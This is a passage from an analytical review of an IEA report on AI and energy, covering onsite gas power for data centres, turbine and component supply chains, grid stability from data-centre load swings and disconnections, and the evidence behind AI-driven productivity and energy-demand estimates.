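| 15 | 1.5 GW | about 28 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | about 3 minutes |
| 17 | 1.7 GW | about 20 seconds |

Fourteen turbines are about as reliable as a weak grid, and the data centre needs 16 or 17 to reach its own reliability target. If each turbine is available only 85% of the time, the site needs 18 to be about as reliable as 14 that are available 95% of the time.

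Smaller turbines reduce the spare capacity a site needs, because each failure removes less power. With 26 turbines of 50 MW, or 1.3 GW, the site would fall short for about two hours a year instead of 27. But the IEA assumes that small turbines cost $2,500 per kilowatt, compared with $2,000 for 100 MW units, so the 26 small turbines would cost $3.25 billion, while 15 of the larger ones would cost $3 billion and be more reliable.

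The calculation is slightly pessimistic because owners can schedule maintenance so that turbines aren't out of service at the same time, and because the data centre doesn't always need the full 1 GW.

Assuming that the turbines fail independently is too optimistic if they all get their gas from the same pipeline. Under that assumption, the chance that five particular turbines are out at the same time is about three in ten million, but if the pipeline fails, they all stop. A pipeline that is available 99.9% of the time would leave the site without power for almost nine hours a year, however many turbines it had. To prevent this, the developer can buy turbines that also run on liquid fuel and store that fuel on the site, or install diesel generators, but either option adds to the cost.

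### The cost of onsite gas

The IEA finds that onsite gas power is usually more expensive than power from the grid. Large industrial customers pay as little as $60/MWh for grid electricity in states such as Texas and Louisiana. With cheap American gas and turbines that are available 95% of the time, onsite power would cost more than grid power in much of the country. At 85% availability, it would cost about $180 to $220/MWh. In Europe, where gas was about three times as expensive in 2025, onsite power would cost $190 to $300/MWh, compared with an average grid price of $150/MWh for industrial customers in the European Union.

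These figures depend heavily on how long the turbines stay in use. The IEA lists its other assumptions, including a 7% cost of capital, an efficiency of 40% and a load factor of 70%, but not the life of the plant. A simple calculation with its inputs and 100 MW turbines gives the following costs for American gas:

| Plant | 20-year life | 5-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 14 turbines, available 95% of the time | about $82/MWh | about $150/MWh |
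| 18 turbines, available 85% of the time | about $95/MWh | about $183/MWh |

Gas accounts for about $34 of each figure, and the turbines for the rest. The calculation leaves out some costs, such as a new gas pipeline. Still, the IEA's American range looks closer to the cost of turbines that must be paid off within a few years, perhaps because the site will later move to the grid. A developer who ran them for 20 years would pay a much smaller premium.

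Developers may accept the higher cost. At $180/MWh instead of $60, electricity for a 1 GW site with a 70% load factor would cost about $740 million more each year. That is about an eighth of the estimated $6 billion a year for its servers and buildings, so the extra cost could be worth paying if the site opens a year or two earlier. The IEA doubts that onsite gas will always be faster, though, because developers also have to wait for turbines, permits and sometimes pipeline capacity.

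Other customers can gain or lose when a data centre has its own power supply. A data centre with its own new plant adds less to the grid's peak load and to the capacity that everyone has to buy. But it pays for less of the existing grid, so the network charge per MWh may be higher for everyone else than if the data centre had connected normally. If it takes over the output of an existing power plant instead, other customers lose that supply and prices may rise. A site that normally runs on its own turbines but uses the grid as a backup could need a lot of grid power at short notice, possibly during a cold spell when gas is scarce.

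### How many onsite gas plants are being built

Developers have planned more than 100 GW of gas plants for data centres worldwide, about 13 GW of which is outside the United States. Few of these plants exist yet. The largest data centre to use onsite power as its main source is in Tennessee. It started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and scaled them down when it got a 150 MW grid connection.

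The IEA used satellite images to follow 63 of the planned plants, with a total capacity of 50 GW:

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction not started | nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
| Completed or nearly completed | 5% | 5% |

Developers began work on much new capacity during the year, but the share completed didn't grow. By February 2026, about 13 GW was at site preparation or a later stage.

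The IEA expects 15–27 GW of onsite gas plants by 2030. To reach the lower figure, developers would need to do little more than finish the projects they have already started. To reach the upper one, they would need to build about twice as much. Because some turbines would be spares, these plants could supply 9–20 GW of data-centre demand.

The IEA also says that onsite projects could cover 6–13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. In the Base Case, American capacity grows by 48 GW, and 6–13% of that is only about 3–6 GW, but most of the 9–20 GW of onsite projects is supposed to be in the United States. Either way, the IEA expects most new data centres to rely on the grid.

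Interest in onsite power has kept growing since April. EPRI's June 2026 report on supply chains noted record orders for gas turbines and described gigawatt-scale purchases of fuel cells as a mainstream option. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, and the IEA says some developers choose them where noise and air pollution limits are strict. They may shorten the wait for equipment, but a site that runs them on gas from a single pipeline is still exposed to interruptions in that pipeline's supply.

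## Supply-chain data and incident records on energy security

Developers who want their own gas plants compete for turbines with utilities that need them to keep the grid supplied. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 to their highest level in 25 years, according to the IEA, and many buyers now have to wait five years or more. A country that needs a gas plant to replace an old coal plant, or to back up its wind and solar farms, might not get the turbines until the 2030s.

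### Who is ordering gas turbines

The IEA concludes that data centres were not the main cause of the worldwide increase in orders. Nearly 60% of the orders came from outside the United States, where orders grew by a third. In most of those countries, data centres have not been a major source of growth in electricity demand. American buyers ordered about 54 GW. Around 10% of this was for plants that would supply data centres directly, and another 24 GW was for states where data centres already use a lot of electricity or are growing fast. Orders also rose sharply in states with few data centres.

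Based on these figures, data centres may have played a larger role than the IEA's conclusion suggests. If 54 GW was a little over 40% of the total, buyers ordered about 130 GW worldwide, compared with about 77 GW in 2024. Orders from outside the United States grew by about 19 GW, so American orders must have grown by about 35 GW, nearly two-thirds of the global increase.

Turbines that would supply data centres directly totalled about 5 GW. Adding the whole 24 GW gives 29 GW, which is less than a quarter of all orders but could be more than half of the increase. That is an upper limit, because utilities in those states also buy turbines for other reasons and were already buying some in 2024. If data centres were behind half of the 24 GW, they would account for about a third of the increase. The IEA's conclusion therefore seems right, though data centres were still a significant cause of the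 increase.

Fear of a shortage adds to turbine orders. The IEA describes companies rushing to reserve turbines as waits get longer and prices rise. As with the connection queues, some of these orders may be for projects that developers will never build.

The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 GW of turbines a year, less than half of what customers ordered in 2025. Jaffe (2026) reported in August that the backlog was growing at all three manufacturers in this table. The planned output is from the IEA.

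| Manufacturer | Backlog | Planned output per year | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 20 GW by mid-2026, 24 GW by 2028 | 5–6 years |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 22 GW in 2025–27, 30 GW by 2028–30 | 2–3 years |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW (large turbines only) | 30% more than before | – |

The calculated times are close to the waits the companies quote. GE Vernova is taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy's lead times are three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*), so some buyers can get turbines in less than five years. GE Vernova's backlog also includes reservations from customers who have not yet placed a firm order. In one quarter, the company signed 20 GW of orders and reservations and shipped 3 GW.

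Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they remember a long period of weak orders. Most are increasing output at existing factories rather than building new ones. High prices have drawn at least one competitor, Italy's Ansaldo, back to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

Reports on demand for gas turbines are mixed. Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, reported in November that Siemens Energy's executives expected orders from many industries, not only data centres. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* described some slowing in orders at GE Vernova, Siemens Energy's American rival.

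Transformers, which raise or lower the voltage wherever a power plant or a large customer joins the grid, take two to three years to arrive. The IEA attributes the delay to shortages of skilled workers and of the special steel used in transformer cores. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer production capacity by 50% by 2030, but a utility that loses a transformer in a storm next year and has no spare may wait as long for a replacement as a data-centre developer waits for a new one.

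### Chinese suppliers and new data-centre designs

AI companies are putting much more computing power into each rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator. A rack of Nvidia's 2020 chips drew about 13 kW, and a rack of its current Blackwell chips draws 130 kW. Nvidia has also announced 600 kW racks. At the usual 400 volts, the cables and power equipment for 600 kW racks would take up as much space as the computers.

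Doubling the voltage to 800 volts halves the current for the same power. The heat lost in a cable depends on the square of the current, so a cable with a quarter of the copper then loses no more than before. Designers also want to replace alternating current with direct current, which needs fewer conversions between the grid and the chip. Both changes require components that come largely from China:

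| Component | Purpose | China's share, according to the IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium nitride chips | Lowering the voltage inside the rack | 99% of refined gallium |
| Silicon carbide chips | Converting grid power to direct current | About 50% of supply |
| Ferrite cores | Solid-state transformers | About 60% of the market |
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Smoothing swings in power use | About 99% of manufacturing capacity |

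The percentages measure different stages of production. China's 99% share of refined gallium doesn't mean that it makes 99% of gallium nitride chips, but manufacturers elsewhere depend on its metal. Buyers can lose an alternative supplier even without export restrictions. China's share of silicon carbide is only 50%, but its producers' rapid growth drove down prices, and the leading American producer went bankrupt in 2025.

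The IEA reports that trade restrictions over the past year have targeted minerals for power electronics, as well as batteries and their components. China has required licences for gallium exports since August 2023. In December 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 but kept the licence requirement. The suspension ends on 27 November 2026, so manufacturers can't rely on it when planning a factory that will run for ten years.

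Losing access to these components would be less dangerous than losing fuel. Power plants may have to shut down within days if gas stops arriving, whereas a cutoff in gallium would make new projects slower or more expensive but leave existing equipment working. Developers could also use older designs, and the IEA expects many data centres to keep using 400-volt alternating current anyway.

Batteries are probably the most important dependence in the table, because the grid needs them too. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of battery storage in 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025, not counting the short-term batteries that protect servers from outages. In the United States, it expects 10–12 GW at data centres and more than 90 GW connected directly to the grid. Lithium iron phosphate batteries are by far the most common type. Sodium-ion batteries could replace some of them, but nearly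 all sodium-ion battery factories are in China as well.

### The Middle East war, helium and attacks on data centres

Before the 2026 war in the Middle East, Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium. Chip factories use the gas to cool their equipment and prevent contamination, and no substitute works as well for making advanced chips. Strikes on the Ras Laffan gas complex damaged Qatar's helium production, and the partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up shipments. The state producer declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery contracts, and prices for immediate delivery rose sharply.

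The IEA cites reports from March that put the cut in annual helium exports at around 14%, which is about 5% of world supply if the figure refers to Qatar's own exports. It puts the temporary loss at about a third of world production, or roughly everything Qatar used to supply. The effect on chipmakers therefore depended mostly on how long the stoppage lasted.

Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips, had been buying more than half of their helium from the Gulf. When the IEA published its report in April, manufacturers were using stocks and other suppliers to keep production going.

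A helium shortage threatens AI companies more than electricity customers. If factories made fewer chips, companies would install fewer servers, and data centres' electricity use would grow more slowly than in the IEA's projections. The war has affected electricity more directly through the gas market. The IEA's market update reported that by mid-2026 the war had raised the cost of generating power in many regions.

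Armed forces have also attacked data centres themselves. The IEA treats this as evidence that data centres are now critical infrastructure, like power stations and telecommunications networks. It doesn't name the sites or estimate the damage in its discussion of physical security, so the discussion is evidence of a real risk but not of its size.

Some of the largest data centres under construction will cost $20–50 billion each, and having that much money in one place makes the risk worse. A company could reduce the risk by spreading its servers over several sites, but it would then need more grid connections.

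The IEA thinks the danger of attack could influence where companies build data centres. The Middle East has a small share of the world's data-centre capacity, so attacks there can interrupt only a small part of the world's computing. But developers have proposed almost 10 GW in the region, many times what it has now. If investors demand a higher return for building there, some of those projects may move to countries where the grid is already short of capacity.

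### Gas in the 2030 fuel mix

The IEA expects power plants to generate just over 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030, more than the 945 TWh they consume in the Base Case, presumably because some electricity is lost before it reaches them. Renewables would supply about 360 TWh, gas about 340 TWh and nuclear power nearly 120 TWh. Coal would supply about 20%, mostly in China. Gas generation for data centres would more than double from its current level, with much of the growth in the United States.

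A gas plant that is 50% efficient needs about 6.8 million British thermal units (MBtu) of gas for each MWh of electricity. Every $1/MBtu increase in the gas price therefore adds $6.80/MWh to its running costs, or about $2.3 billion a year for 340 TWh. American gas costs around $4/MBtu in the IEA's calculations, while European gas averaged about $12/MBtu in 2025. A plant paying the European price instead of the American one would need to charge about $55/MWh more.

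Other customers are also exposed to gas prices. In hours when gas plants set the wholesale electricity price, a $1 increase in the gas price adds about $7/MWh to the electricity price. Data centres can make such hours more common by keeping gas plants running when cheaper plants would otherwise have been enough.

American export terminals are full, as Watten and colleagues noted, so further price rises abroad have less effect on American gas buyers. Extra demand from American power plants, however, may have more effect on them.

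A tech company can protect itself with a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular generator, usually at a fixed price. A PPA with a wind farm fixes the company's costs, but on a calm evening its data centre still draws grid power, which may come from gas. The IEA finds that a combination of wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of a data centre's demand hour by hour at about the same cost as contracts that match it only over a year. That would reduce both the need for gas and the company's exposure to gas prices.

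Gas also has to reach the power plant. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, assesses this risk before each winter. In its November 2026 assessment, NERC warned that limits on pipelines and transmission lines could cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England during extreme weather (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). During cold spells, households need gas for heating at the same time as power plants need it to generate electricity. Onsite plants face the same risk if they depend on the same pipelines.

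Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* reports that NERC expected demand to rise in 21 of the 23 regions it assessed, with data centres as one of several causes. NERC also found that the supply outlook had improved. Its warning therefore concerns possible shortages in particular places during unusually bad weather, not a general shortage this winter.

### Power swings within a second

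Older data centres use power fairly steadily because their servers do many unrelated jobs. In an AI data centre, thousands of chips may work on one job, all calculating at the same time and then pausing to exchange data. The site's power use rises and falls with them. According to the IEA, the servers' power use repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second.

The IEA cites a case, documented by Elevate Energy Consulting, in which power demand from part of a data centre used for AI training rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Gas turbines can't respond that fast. Even turbines based on aircraft engines, which are among the quickest available, can increase their output by only about half their capacity per minute once running, so a group with a total capacity of 100 MW would take about 29 seconds to produce the extra 24 MW.

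A battery could fill the gap by supplying nearly 24 MW at first, then less as the turbines caught up. This would take only about 0.1 MWh in total, roughly what a large electric car's battery holds. But no ordinary car battery can deliver 24 MW, so the operator would need a much larger battery, even though most of its energy would go unused.

Very fast swings would also wear out a battery, so operators can use capacitors for changes that last milliseconds and lithium-ion batteries for those that last seconds or minutes. Capacitors store little energy but charge and discharge almost instantly. Software can help by giving the chips pointless calculations during pauses, but this wastes electricity.

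A swing of 24 MW is small for a large grid, but if a 1 GW data centre's demand swung by half its capacity, the change would be 500 MW, about as much as a medium-sized power plant switching on or off. Smaller swings can also damage a nearby generator if they repeat at a frequency at which its shaft naturally twists, because the vibrations can build up.

Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that AI power swings could "cause physical damage" to the grid, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*. Those companies design, buy and use the chips, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. The article adds that operators usually don't have to share data about these swings, so it is hard for others to find out how often they happen.

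### When many data centres leave the grid at once

A data centre's protection against power failures can create a problem for the grid. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit on a line, the voltage drops across the surrounding area, usually for a fraction of a second. Most homes and factories stay connected, but a data centre's uninterruptible power supply switches its servers to battery power as soon as the voltage drops. If dozens of sites switch over together, the grid suddenly loses a large amount of demand.

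Power plants then produce more than customers use, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Operators have to reduce generation quickly. If either goes too high, some plants disconnect to avoid damage, and the surplus can turn into a shortage.

In July 2024, data centres in the eastern United States disconnected from the grid after a fault on a single line, removing about 1,500 MW of demand. NERC's investigation found that the line had automatically tried to reconnect several times, causing a series of voltage dips. Many of the data centres had systems that switched to backup power after three dips within a minute and stayed on it until staff reconnected them by hand. There was no blackout, but operators had to bring the voltage down.

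*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres in PJM dropped 3 GW of load within seconds in 2026, twice as much as in 2024. This is less than 2% of PJM's forecast peak demand for 2028/29, but the share would be larger on a mild night, and voltage problems are worst near the sites that disconnect. As data-centre clusters grow, the same fault can affect more load.

NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted earlier losses of this kind. Planners' computer models were based on experience with motors, heaters and lights, and did not represent how data centres' protection systems worked. In September 2025, NERC asked grid companies about their preparations and found that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres.

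On 4 May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert, *Essential Action to Industry*. The full title of the document's subject is NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), and it lists seven actions for grid companies. For example, they should:

- find out how fast each data centre's load can change, and at what voltage it disconnects and reconnects
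- study what would happen if many data centres in an area disconnected together
- test new sites, where possible, with voltages 10% above and below normal
- install recorders that show how a site behaves during a fault
- repeat their studies when a site changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training

The alert required grid companies to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for ignoring its recommendations. The alert didn't go to data centres, which control the settings that cause the problem.

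NERC wants to change this by requiring large data centres to register with it and follow its standards. Its draft criteria from May covered sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts or more and have over 1 MW of computing equipment. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) set December as the target for NERC's board to adopt the first standard.

The proposed standards then passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to federal regulators (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

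The same backup systems can help the grid if data centres use them in a planned way. Skinner reported that in an emergency this winter, grid operators could ask the US Department of Energy for authority to order large customers onto their backup generators. A 3 GW reduction could prevent a blackout if operators request it during a shortage, but it might help cause one if it happens without warning.

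### AI tools for grid reliability

Grid companies also use AI to prevent failures. A transformer that is about to fail may get hotter or vibrate differently, and software can learn to recognise these signs in sensor data. The company can then repair the transformer before it breaks down, which is especially useful when a replacement takes two to three years.

The IEA reports that AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers in the United States and have significantly reduced outages. Both figures come from C3.ai, which sells this kind of software. The IEA doesn't give the number of outages before and after utilities adopted the tools, or compare the monitored transformers with similar ones that utilities inspect in the usual way. The figures are good evidence that utilities have bought the software, but not of how well it works.

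In Europe, an AI platform controls more than 1.5 million heating, ventilation and air-conditioning devices in 250,000 buildings across eight countries. The IEA credits it with 2 GW of demand response, which means cutting or shifting electricity use when the grid is under stress. That is about 1.3 kW per device, which is plausible if most are running. In mild weather, when many are off, the platform could offer much less. The IEA doesn't make clear whether 2 GW is the most the platform could cut or an amount it has cut during an emergency.

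A wind forecasting model in Chile is up to 15% more accurate than earlier industry standards, according to the IEA. That figure is a maximum, so the improvement is probably often smaller. Grid operators keep other power plants ready in case the wind drops unexpectedly. With a 15% improvement, a usual error of 100 MW for a group of wind farms would fall to 85 MW, and operators could keep a little less in reserve and waste less wind power.

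The European and Chilean figures seem to come from case studies in the agency's Energy and AI Observatory. According to the IEA's work plan for 2025–2026, the agency gathered these from partners in the energy and tech industries and summarised them, so they are likely to be success stories from companies that sell or use the tools. Companies with disappointing results have less reason to volunteer them, and many energy companies haven't adopted such tools because they lack the skills or data.

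These benefits also don't depend on building more very large AI data centres. Many commercial tools for the energy sector use older machine-learning methods, and specialised models often need a tiny fraction of the computing power of a leading chatbot. A utility could still use AI to monitor its electrical transformers if construction of AI data centres stopped. Research on large models has improved weather forecasting and other specialised tools, but the security benefits of AI don't come directly from the electricity that the largest data centres use.

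### Cyberattacks

The IEA warns that AI can make cyberattacks easier and more powerful, while a more digital energy system gives attackers more targets. According to its work plan, AI also provides tools for defence. AI can help attackers find software weaknesses or write convincing fraudulent messages, and help defenders find the same weaknesses first or notice unusual network activity.

The IEA describes this risk only in general terms, whereas the sudden loss of 3 GW in PJM was a measured event. The agency doesn't estimate how likely a successful attack is or whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

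Some of the tools that make the grid more flexible could also make an attack more serious. An attacker who took over a platform controlling 2 GW of heating and cooling could try to switch many devices on or off together, with an effect similar to data centres disconnecting at once. A faulty software update could do the same. Grid companies can limit the damage by restricting how much load a single system can change at a time and by making sure staff can still run essential equipment by hand.

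## Economic models, share prices and company surveys on the wider economy

AI could also change energy use outside data centres. If it makes workers more productive, people will earn more, and they will spend some of the extra income on travel, heating and manufactured goods. In chapter eleven, the IEA estimates how much energy this would take, starting from growth figures from OECD economists.

### From faster tasks to a larger economy

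The economists began with trials in which some workers used AI for a task and others did not. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, cite gains of between 14% in customer service and 56% in coding. They use a more cautious 30%, based on the three most precise estimates. For each sector in each country, they then calculate

productivity gain = 30% × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

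A task counts as exposed if a language model from 2023 could help someone do it at least 50% faster. The central case also includes tasks that need extra software built around the model, which brings the exposed share to 30% to 60% of all tasks, depending on the country.

On average, about 4% of firms in OECD countries use AI intensively in their core work. In the central case, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, which reached 40% of American firms within ten years of becoming easy to use. The slow case follows electricity, which reached 23%, and the fast case follows mobile phones, which reached 60%.

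If half of a sector's tasks are exposed to AI and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, the sector's productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6% over ten years. If only a tenth of the tasks are exposed, productivity rises by 1.2%.

The economists put these gains into a model of trade between 76 countries, with 45 sectors in each. When banks or software firms become more productive, their prices fall, which helps customers at home and abroad but takes business away from foreign competitors. The economists then multiply the result by 1.5 to allow for the extra investment that higher productivity tends to bring.

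In the central case, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, with the United States near the top of that range and Mexico and Colombia near the bottom. Using this work, the IEA puts world GDP in 2035 at 1.3–3.8% above what it would otherwise be. It then runs its own energy models for each major economy and gets an increase in world energy demand of 0.9–2.6%, or 6–19 exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is about 278 TWh. The United Kingdom uses roughly 6 EJ a year, and Japan uses roughly 19 EJ.

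### Why energy demand rises by less than GDP

Dividing the energy increase by the GDP increase gives about 0.7 at both ends of the range, so an economy that is 1% larger would use about 0.7% more energy. Economists call this ratio an elasticity.

It is below one partly because much of the growth would come from finance, software and professional services, which use little energy for each dollar they earn. People in rich countries also don't heat their homes twice as much when their income doubles. Energy use per person there has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while GDP per person has risen by a quarter. In poorer countries, where more families are still buying their first car or air conditioner, higher incomes raise energy use more directly.

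Since 2000, world energy demand has grown by 1.9% a year and GDP by 3.3%, a ratio of 0.58. Cars, boilers and power plants became more efficient over those years, which held demand down. The IEA compares two versions of 2035, with and without the AI boost, and most of the efficiency improvements are the same in both, so the lower historical ratio doesn't show that 0.7 is too high.

In its executive summary, the IEA puts the increase in energy demand at 1–4% instead of the chapter's 0.9–2.6%. The GDP range of 1.3–3.8% rounds to 1–4%, so someone may have copied the GDP figures by mistake. At the top of the range, a 4% increase in energy demand would slightly exceed the 3.8% increase in GDP, contradicting the claim that energy demand rises by less than GDP.

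The summary also describes the effects as concentrated in advanced economies, which fits the extra income better than the extra energy. In emerging and developing economies, the IEA expects energy demand to grow by about 13% by 2035 without the AI boost, and by 16% at the top of its AI range. Those countries use a little over 400 EJ a year, so the difference is around 12 EJ, well over half of the 19 EJ of extra demand. In advanced economies, the AI boost would at most cancel out the fall in energy demand that the IEA otherwise expects.

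### What the productivity trials found

The IEA describes the evidence from trials as "a consistent signal" and lists six studies, all as showing that workers were faster or more productive with AI. It wrongly lists a trial by Becker and colleagues as showing that software developers finished tasks 19% faster with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), their paper on the trial, reports that the developers took 19% longer.

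Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers had expected AI to cut completion time by 24%.

The mistake doesn't affect the GDP estimate, because Filippucci and colleagues did not use this trial. Their range for other kinds of work also agrees with the IEA's list, which gives 15% for customer support and 55.8% for the most favourable coding trial. But the results were less consistent than the IEA suggests.

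The slowdown finding is also out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial were 18% faster with AI and the new recruits were 4% faster, but both margins of error include zero.

The true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and these tended to be the ones where AI would have helped most. The researchers think AI probably did speed developers up, but they consider the data too unreliable to show by how much. So "19% faster" may be close to the truth for late 2025, although the cited trial found the opposite.

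An earlier trial of 96 Google engineers also found that AI made them faster. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated the improvement at about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

Workers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026), the research group behind the two Becker trials, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may misjudge how much AI helps them, since the developers in the 2025 trial overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates in the survey.

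Even when individual tasks get faster, a company may not produce much more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents increased the amount of new code by 30%, but the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues still had to review the code, which took longer, and more of it needed changes.

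This is a problem for the OECD's formula, which treats time saved on a task as a gain for the whole sector. The formula is proportional, so replacing 30% with 20% would reduce the GDP range to about 0.9–2.5% and the energy range to about 0.6–1.7%. But firms have ten years to reorganise their work, and AI may take over much of the reviewing too.

### Productivity in 2026 and faster-growth forecasts

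The IEA notes that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, one of the best results in two decades, but says the causes are uncertain. A year later, the rate was 3.6%, and only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

Productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, so growth over a full year is a better guide. Nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It must therefore have grown at a rate of only about 1.6% in the three quarters before the latest one.

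These figures show no clear sign of an AI boom, but they are compatible with the OECD estimate. If AI were already adding 0.9 percentage points a year, growth from everything else would be 1.2%, which is low but possible. The economists also expect AI to spread slowly at first and faster later, so most of the gains would come after 2026.

Two of the assumptions made by Filippucci and colleagues already look cautious. The number of firms using AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that, on this path, 60% of firms would use AI in ten years, as in their fast case. They also judge which tasks AI can help with by what language models could do in 2023 with some extra software, whereas today's agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

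AI may also be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence for this from the published version, so outsiders can't check it.

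Other forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. The most pessimistic one the IEA cites is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise GDP by a total of 0.9–1.6% over ten years. The IEA equates this with "0.55 percentage points of additional productivity growth". That figure must be the total for the decade, not a yearly rate, since Filippucci and colleagues put Acemoglu's estimate at less than 0.1 points a year.

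Economists at the World Trade Organization are much more optimistic, estimating that AI could raise world GDP by 12–13% by 2040, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online trade. If that growth came evenly from 2025, GDP would be about 8% higher in 2035. With the IEA's ratio of 0.7, energy demand would be nearly 6%, or about 40 EJ, higher, which is twice the top of the IEA's range.

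The ratio might not stay at 0.7, because it depends on AI mainly helping office work. If AI-controlled robots made it much cheaper to build houses, cars and factories, the extra growth would need far more steel, cement and fuel. The OECD economists left robots out because their effect is so uncertain.

The IEA's chapter on robotics gives reasons to expect this to take time. Factories installed about 550,000 industrial robots in 2024, and yearly installations have hardly changed recently. Humanoid robots for industry cost at least $100,000. Some multi-purpose robots run for only one or two hours on a charge. Working a full shift would require batteries that store about twice as much energy for their weight, which would take around ten years to develop at the current rate of progress. Faster AI research could shorten this. The IEA cites economists' scenarios in which AI that matches human abilities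 makes GDP grow by 18% a year. The economy would then be five times as large after ten years, and a ratio based on changes of a few per cent would be of little use.

The extra 6–19 EJ could instead be too high, because it may count some of AI's effect twice. Ordinary growth forecasts already include some technological progress, and part of that progress is AI. Filippucci and colleagues warn against simply adding their figures to such forecasts. The IEA adds the AI boost to its baseline anyway, while acknowledging that the two are hard to separate.

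### Energy savings and the shortage of skills

AI can also reduce energy use, for example by adjusting a blast furnace, planning delivery routes or turning off the heating in empty offices. The IEA estimates that known uses like these could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035 if they spread through whole sectors. That is about 3% of the energy that households, vehicles and companies consume today. Industry accounts for about 8 EJ of the savings.

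The IEA expects AI to lower energy costs in energy-intensive industries such as steel and aluminium, but it gives the reduction as 3–10 percentage points in one place and 3–10% in another. If energy makes up 40% of a steelmaker's costs, a 5% cut in its energy bill lowers total costs by 2%, while a cut of five percentage points would lower them by 5%. The IEA probably means a percentage of the energy bill, because it finds the largest reductions in light industry, where energy is a small part of total costs. A 2% saving would still help a steelmaker with thin profits.

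The 13.5 EJ is the IEA's estimate of how much energy companies could save, not a forecast. The agency scaled it up from individual case studies, and a tool that works in a modern plant with thousands of sensors may do little in an old one. Much of the necessary equipment isn't connected yet. Smart meters make up about 43% of the world's electricity meters and only 10–15% of gas meters.

In a 2025 survey, the IEA asked energy companies to name the greatest barrier to using AI and digital technologies in their daily operations. The most common answer was a lack of digital skills among their staff. Other answers included not knowing what AI could do for them, worries about data protection, and cost.

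In hiring data from 2018 to 2024, the share of AI specialists among employees was on average 40% lower in utilities, oil, gas and mining than in industries such as finance, education and media. Consultants can fill some of the gap, but they often know little about energy markets and regulation.

Training wouldn't solve everything, because many regulators let utilities earn a return on the equipment they buy. A utility may therefore make more money by building a new power line than by using software to get more out of an old one. A survey of companies' daily operations could easily miss this incentive, because managers may not think of it as a barrier to AI.

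### Why the IEA gives no net figure

The IEA now has three estimates of how AI could affect energy use in 2035. It includes only the data-centre figures, which it considers the most reliable, in its *World Energy Outlook* scenarios.

| Effect | Size in 2035 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 2.5–6.1 EJ of electricity (700–1,700 TWh) | Server shipments and project tracking |
| Faster economic growth | 6–19 EJ more | OECD growth model and IEA energy models |
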